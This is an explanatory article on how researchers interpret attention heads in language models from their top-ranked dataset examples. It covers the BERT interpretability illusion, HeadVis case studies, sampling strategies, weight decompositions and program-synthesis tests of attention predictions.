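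Starting with the top-ranked texts also makes sense because a larger head output can change the prediction more, and a behaviour is usually easiest to recognise where it is strongest. For head 10.7, the 5% of tokens where ablating the head did the most damage accounted for half of its benefit. But 5% of a million tokens is 50,000, far more than anyone will read, and the other half of the benefit came from the remaining 95%.

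The top-ranked texts can also show a behavior that makes up the smaller part of a head's total output. In the earlier example of a head that copies digits and completes web addresses, the top 100 tokens are all digits. But over a million tokens, the output norms add up to about 600 for the digits (100 tokens at about 6 each) and about 40,000 for the web addresses (10,000 tokens at about 4 each).

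### The interpretability illusion in BERT

The best-known warning about top-ranked texts concerns neurons and directions. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) treated each of the 768 entries in the vector that BERT's last layer produces at a text's opening marker as a neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through the model: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. They then read each neuron's top ten sentences from each source separately.

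For neuron 221, the top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940". In the top texts from the novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had seen only one of these lists could have confidently explained the neuron, but the explanation would have failed on the other two sources.

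To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew the sentences' source, but not whether the sentences were top-ranked or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

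Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

The result for random directions is the most worrying one for anyone who ranks texts. There was no reason to expect the model to use those directions, but their top sentences looked as meaningful as the neurons' did. A clear pattern in a top list therefore shows that the texts resemble one another, not that the model detects what they share. The comparison isn't quite representative of neurons in general, because these "neurons" are entries of the running state, which, like the entries of a value vector, needn't mean anything on their own. Neurons in MLP layers might have done better than random directions.

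Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion to three causes. First, sentences from the four sources lie in different regions of BERT's vector space, where a linear classifier could easily tell most of the sources apart, so each source has its own extreme sentences in any direction. Second, sentences that lie close together tend to have similar subjects, so the ten at the extreme often form a coherent group. Third, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator reported 0.56 patterns per set and another reported 1.6.

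A few odd sentences also ranked highly for many neurons. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons, and the most unusual 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of all the top places. Removing these sentences didn't eliminate the illusion.

Attention heads could produce the same illusion, because a ranking by attention or output norm also picks extreme cases. A researcher could test for it by ranking texts along random directions in a head's output and showing those lists to the same people who read the head's own lists. If they find patterns just as often in the random lists, the patterns in the head's own lists are poor evidence of what the head does.

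### A head with three behaviours

HeadVis gives some idea of what happens with real heads. Luger and colleagues published it in May 2026 with case studies of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three of its views matter here:

- **Dataset examples**, grouped by largest attention weight. Each token's colour shows the most attention it gives to any one token.
- **Principal components.** HeadVis takes the token pairs for which the head writes the longest vectors, collects their queries, keys and outputs, and plots each set along the few directions in which it varies most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours.
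- **Feature attributions.** For a single token pair, the tool splits the match score into contributions from pairs of features, and does the same for the output.

One early-layer head was already known for measuring the width of a line of text by attending from one newline to an earlier one. The dataset examples showed that it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the tokenizer splits into those two pieces.

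The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the plots of queries, keys and outputs. Luger and colleagues coloured the points using fixed rules about the tokens, so the plot didn't influence how they were labelled. Few of the examples they browsed fell outside the three behaviours. This is good evidence that the head is polysemantic, and ordinary dataset examples were enough to reveal it. They propose a more direct test, not yet carried out, that would split the head into three smaller ones and check that together they reproduce the original.

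The examples were less reliable about the details of a behaviour. Both the attention patterns and the feature attributions suggested that the head handles every year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues tried each year in turn in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986.

Nobody noticed this before because a list of strong responses contains only years on which the head responds, and 13 missing years out of 1,000 don't stand out. Finding the gap requires looking at years on which the head might have responded but didn't.

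### A head first studied on multiple-choice questions

Earlier work singled out another head because it selects the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. None of its top examples in HeadVis is a multiple-choice question. This isn't a fault in the ranking, since such questions make up a small part of the data and a whole head is unlikely to be used only for them.

The top examples gave only a vague idea of what the head does instead, which Luger and colleagues say is typical of heads in middle layers. The principal components didn't help either, because the points formed one continuous cloud.

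Feature attributions were more informative. In each text examined, the head copied content from the token it attended to. Its attention depended on a match between a key feature for content the model had marked as relevant and a query feature for being about to produce such content. In a multiple-choice question, the relevant content was the correct answer. The same pattern held in a text that classified sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers, but the features differed in each text.

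That leaves open whether the head has one general behaviour or many specific ones. To investigate, Luger and colleagues multiplied the "correct answer" feature by the head's key matrix and searched for other features that ended up close to it. The nearest ones also marked relevant content, but in broader contexts than multiple choice. These features are nearly at right angles in the running state, so the head's key matrix brings them together. By contrast, the nearest features for the line-width head's years behaviour were all about years.

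Their best guess is that the head has a single, broad behaviour. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and their description, "repeats whatever is relevant", is too vague to check against the rest. It could fit almost any text in which something recurs.

### A head that attends to the odd one out

A third head, also from the middle layers, attends mostly between places, but also between some people and sports teams. In one text it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. Luger and colleagues began to suspect that the head avoids pairs that belong together.

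They tested this with 185 sentences, each of which named five cities and stated that all were in one country, when one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. By chance, this would happen in 20%.

The head's weights are consistent with this result. With the averages subtracted, a country's query vector had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of foreign cities. In the running state, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's matrices reverse the sign of the similarity. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression.

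Many of the dataset examples still didn't make sense after that. Some contained no places, and in others the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does, even with places.

In the puzzling pair mentioned earlier, the head gave 0.87 of its attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to a seemingly unrelated "a". The text was about a trip to Zambia. The feature pair that contributed most to the match score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head in the model had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit, and written Zambian features at "a". The head was therefore attending from "Ivory" to information about Zambia, stored at a token where a reader would not expect to find it.

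Luger and colleagues then replaced "Ivory Coast" in the text with "Zambia", and the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, it fell to 0.10. These drops support same-set suppression. However, the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27, well above 0.08 but far below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast", or its place in this text, must have added to the attention.

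This example is hard to read because of what the list displays, so a better scoring rule wouldn't have helped. Showing the strongest features at each key token next to the word itself would help. This would require a trained set of features, but they would only need to be computed for the tokens someone will read.

Luger and colleagues picked these heads because they were instructive, and they call the line-width head unusually simple, so the case studies can't show how often top examples mislead. But a survey of GPT-2 small by Kissane and colleagues suggests that about 90% of that model's heads have several roles.

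### Sampling below the top

The simplest remedy is to read some lower-ranked texts too. Suppose the head that handles digits and web addresses also writes a vector of norm 0.02 at all other tokens. The table shows how many tokens of each kind a reader can expect among 30 from a dataset of a million.

| Way of choosing 30 tokens | Digits | Web addresses | Idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest output norm | 30 | 0 | 0 |
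| At random | 0.003 | 0.3 | 29.7 |
| At random, in proportion to output norm | 0.3 | 19.9 | 9.8 |
| Ten each with norms below 2, from 2 to 5, and above 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Only sampling by bands of output norm reliably shows both behaviours. Sampling in proportion to the norm better shows how much of the head's total output each behaviour accounts for. Random tokens reveal little about what the head does, but they show what ordinary text looks like. If half of a head's top texts mention a country, it helps to know how many of the random texts do.

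The bands should divide the range of scores, because bands with equal numbers of examples can be almost identical. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) sorted a head's larger attention weights into four groups of equal size. In its example from the first layer of GPT-2 small, the weights in the top three groups ran from 0.975 to 1.000, and every listed example in those groups was a token attending to itself. The last group covered everything from 0.014 to 0.975, including the only two cases where the head attended to another token.

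A researcher can also use the whole range of activations without reading any texts. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. Within a single source, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It happened in all four sources for only 1.9% of pairs, but chance would produce almost none, so some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. The same check would work for a head's output norm, though it can detect only trends in single words and would miss something like same-set suppression.

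To find texts where a head should respond but doesn't, it is better to sample texts that match the explanation. Neither of the other kinds of sampling is much use for this, because such texts are hard to pick out from the others on which the head is inactive. If the top texts suggest that a head handles years, one can collect random texts that contain years and record the head's response to each. Web text often mentions the 1990s, so this would probably have exposed the cut-off at 1986. It would also find some of the distracting words that suppress a feature. Friedman and colleagues found that 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a feature's trigger pattern also contained a distractor, so twenty random matches would include one to five such cases on average.

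### Grouping before ranking

Sampling by score separates behaviours only if they differ in strength. If the line-width head writes equally long vectors for years and for newlines, every score band will contain both behaviours. Clustering the head's outputs and then ranking the texts within each cluster produces a separate list for each behaviour.

The choice of token pairs also matters, because HeadVis plots the pairs with the longest outputs and so may miss a behaviour that is always weak. A lower cut-off would include it, and scaling all outputs to the same length would keep strong and weak cases of one behaviour together. Luger and colleagues treat their plots as a source of hypotheses, because two behaviours may differ only in directions that the plot leaves out. The directions that vary most may also not affect the attention. Clustering sometimes yields nothing useful, as with the answer-selection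 head.

One could instead group the responses by their causes. *DUNE* (2026) does this for units in image models. It records which units in the previous layer drove each activation, groups the activations by those records, and replaces the original unit with several whose activations add up exactly to the original's. For a head, these records could be the feature pairs that contribute to each match score.

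Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*, divide a head using its weights, before they look at any text. A standard decomposition writes the matrix that produces the match scores as a sum:

W_Qᵀ W_K = Σₙ λₙ qₙ kₙᵀ

Here λₙ is a positive number, and qₙ and kₙ are vectors of length 1. Term n adds λₙ (qₙ · xᵢ)(kₙ · xⱼ) to the match score between query token i and key token j. Each qₙ and kₙ is a direction in the running state, so one can rank texts along it, as with a neuron.

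Cho and colleagues took the three largest terms for every head in Llama 3.2-1B, along with similar directions for the value side, and had a language model label each direction from example texts. For one head in layer 11, the labels for one pair of query and key directions were about festivals, particularly Christmas, and about months, holidays and seasonal events. The model labelled one of the head's value directions as being about pumpkin spice and Halloween, and another of its query directions as "from [place]". When the researchers set λ for the holiday pair to zero, the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween" weakened, so this term contributes to that attention.

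They also measured how well the labels predicted which texts would activate a direction. The two labels for the holiday pair scored 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.143 for random guessing. Cho and colleagues say that these scores don't show that the directions are meaningful, because earlier work found that automatic labelling also gives plausible explanations for random features. Bolukbasi and colleagues had the same problem with human readers. The deletion test is better evidence, though it covers few heads.

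The decomposition may mix several of a head's real behaviours into one query direction, because the directions it finds within a head are always at right angles to one another and the behaviours need not be.

Some behaviours may also not be visible in any single head. Luger and colleagues would like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak responses of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when it responds strongly, but they had no confirmed example in May 2026. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues that one function may be distributed across heads and that one head may take part in several functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), which decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations, reports that the units it finds in attention layers usually span several heads. If that holds widely, reading further down one head's list will reveal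 fragments of behaviour that make sense only when read with other heads' lists.

### Several datasets and edited tokens

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an explanation on several datasets. Each dataset needs its own list of top-ranked texts, not just a place in a pooled list. When the researchers compared the top ten activations from two datasets for the same neuron, the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, the tenth-highest value from one dataset exceeded the highest value from the other, so a pooled top ten would contain nothing from the second dataset.

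The same goes for heads. Guo and colleagues found that one Llama-2-7B head matters mainly for code. A list made from Wikipedia alone might rank texts by small differences in activation, even though they all barely activate this head.

Editing tokens can identify which part of a text the head responds to. Using several datasets doesn't do this, though it can reveal that an explanation is too narrow. Swapping "Ivory Coast" for "Zambia" left the rest of the text unchanged, so the swap must have caused the change in attention. Trying each year in turn revealed an exact boundary that would have taken many natural examples to find.

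Edited texts are limited because the researcher has to know what to change. The 185 sentences about cities came after the guess about same-set suppression and showed that it was right for sentences of that form. They couldn't show that many of the head's dataset examples are about something else. Researchers therefore need both edited and natural texts, and an explanation that fits only the edited ones is incomplete.

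### Predicting attention on unseen texts

The strictest check is to turn the explanation into predictions and score them on new texts. Most of these explanations are too vague for that, but a computer program isn't. Hayes and colleagues gave a language model examples of one head's attention and had it write a Python program that predicts the full attention pattern from the text alone. They did this for every head in BERT and three GPT-type models, using short, simple children's stories, and scored the programs on stories that the language model hadn't seen. The score divides the overlap between the real and predicted patterns by their combined extent:

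score = Σᵢⱼ min(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ) / Σᵢⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, Âᵢⱼ)

Here A is the real attention and Â the prediction. A perfect prediction scores 1.

| Model | Program written for the head | Best program from the whole library | Heads for which another head's program was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.46 | 0.61 | 95.8% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.28 | 0.67 | 99.9% |

(These averages come from the appendix. The main text gives higher ones for the best programs, 0.69 and 0.74.)

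So a program based on a head's own examples was hardly ever the best description of that head. Picking the best of many programs always brings some advantage, but an increase from 0.28 to 0.67 is too large to dismiss. Hayes and colleagues conclude that some programs are general enough to fit many heads. The increase also suggests that the language model often fitted its programs too closely to the examples it was given. Hayes and colleagues didn't compare their mixture of strong and weak examples with a list of the strongest ones, so the experiment can't show whether the wider sampling helped.

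The high scores are also less impressive than they look, because many of GPT-2's heads were best matched by programs that attend mainly to the first token. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the first token and the remaining 0.1 to the tokens it detects. A program that puts all its attention on the first token scores 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.82, without identifying what the head detects.

Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention patterns with the programs' patterns, starting with the best-matched heads. In TinyLlama, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads this way worked no better than deleting them. They think this is because the first heads they replaced were mostly attention sinks, whose output has little effect on the model. Leaving the first token out of the score, and counting only query tokens where the head's output norm is high, would better show whether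 a program describes the head when it is active.
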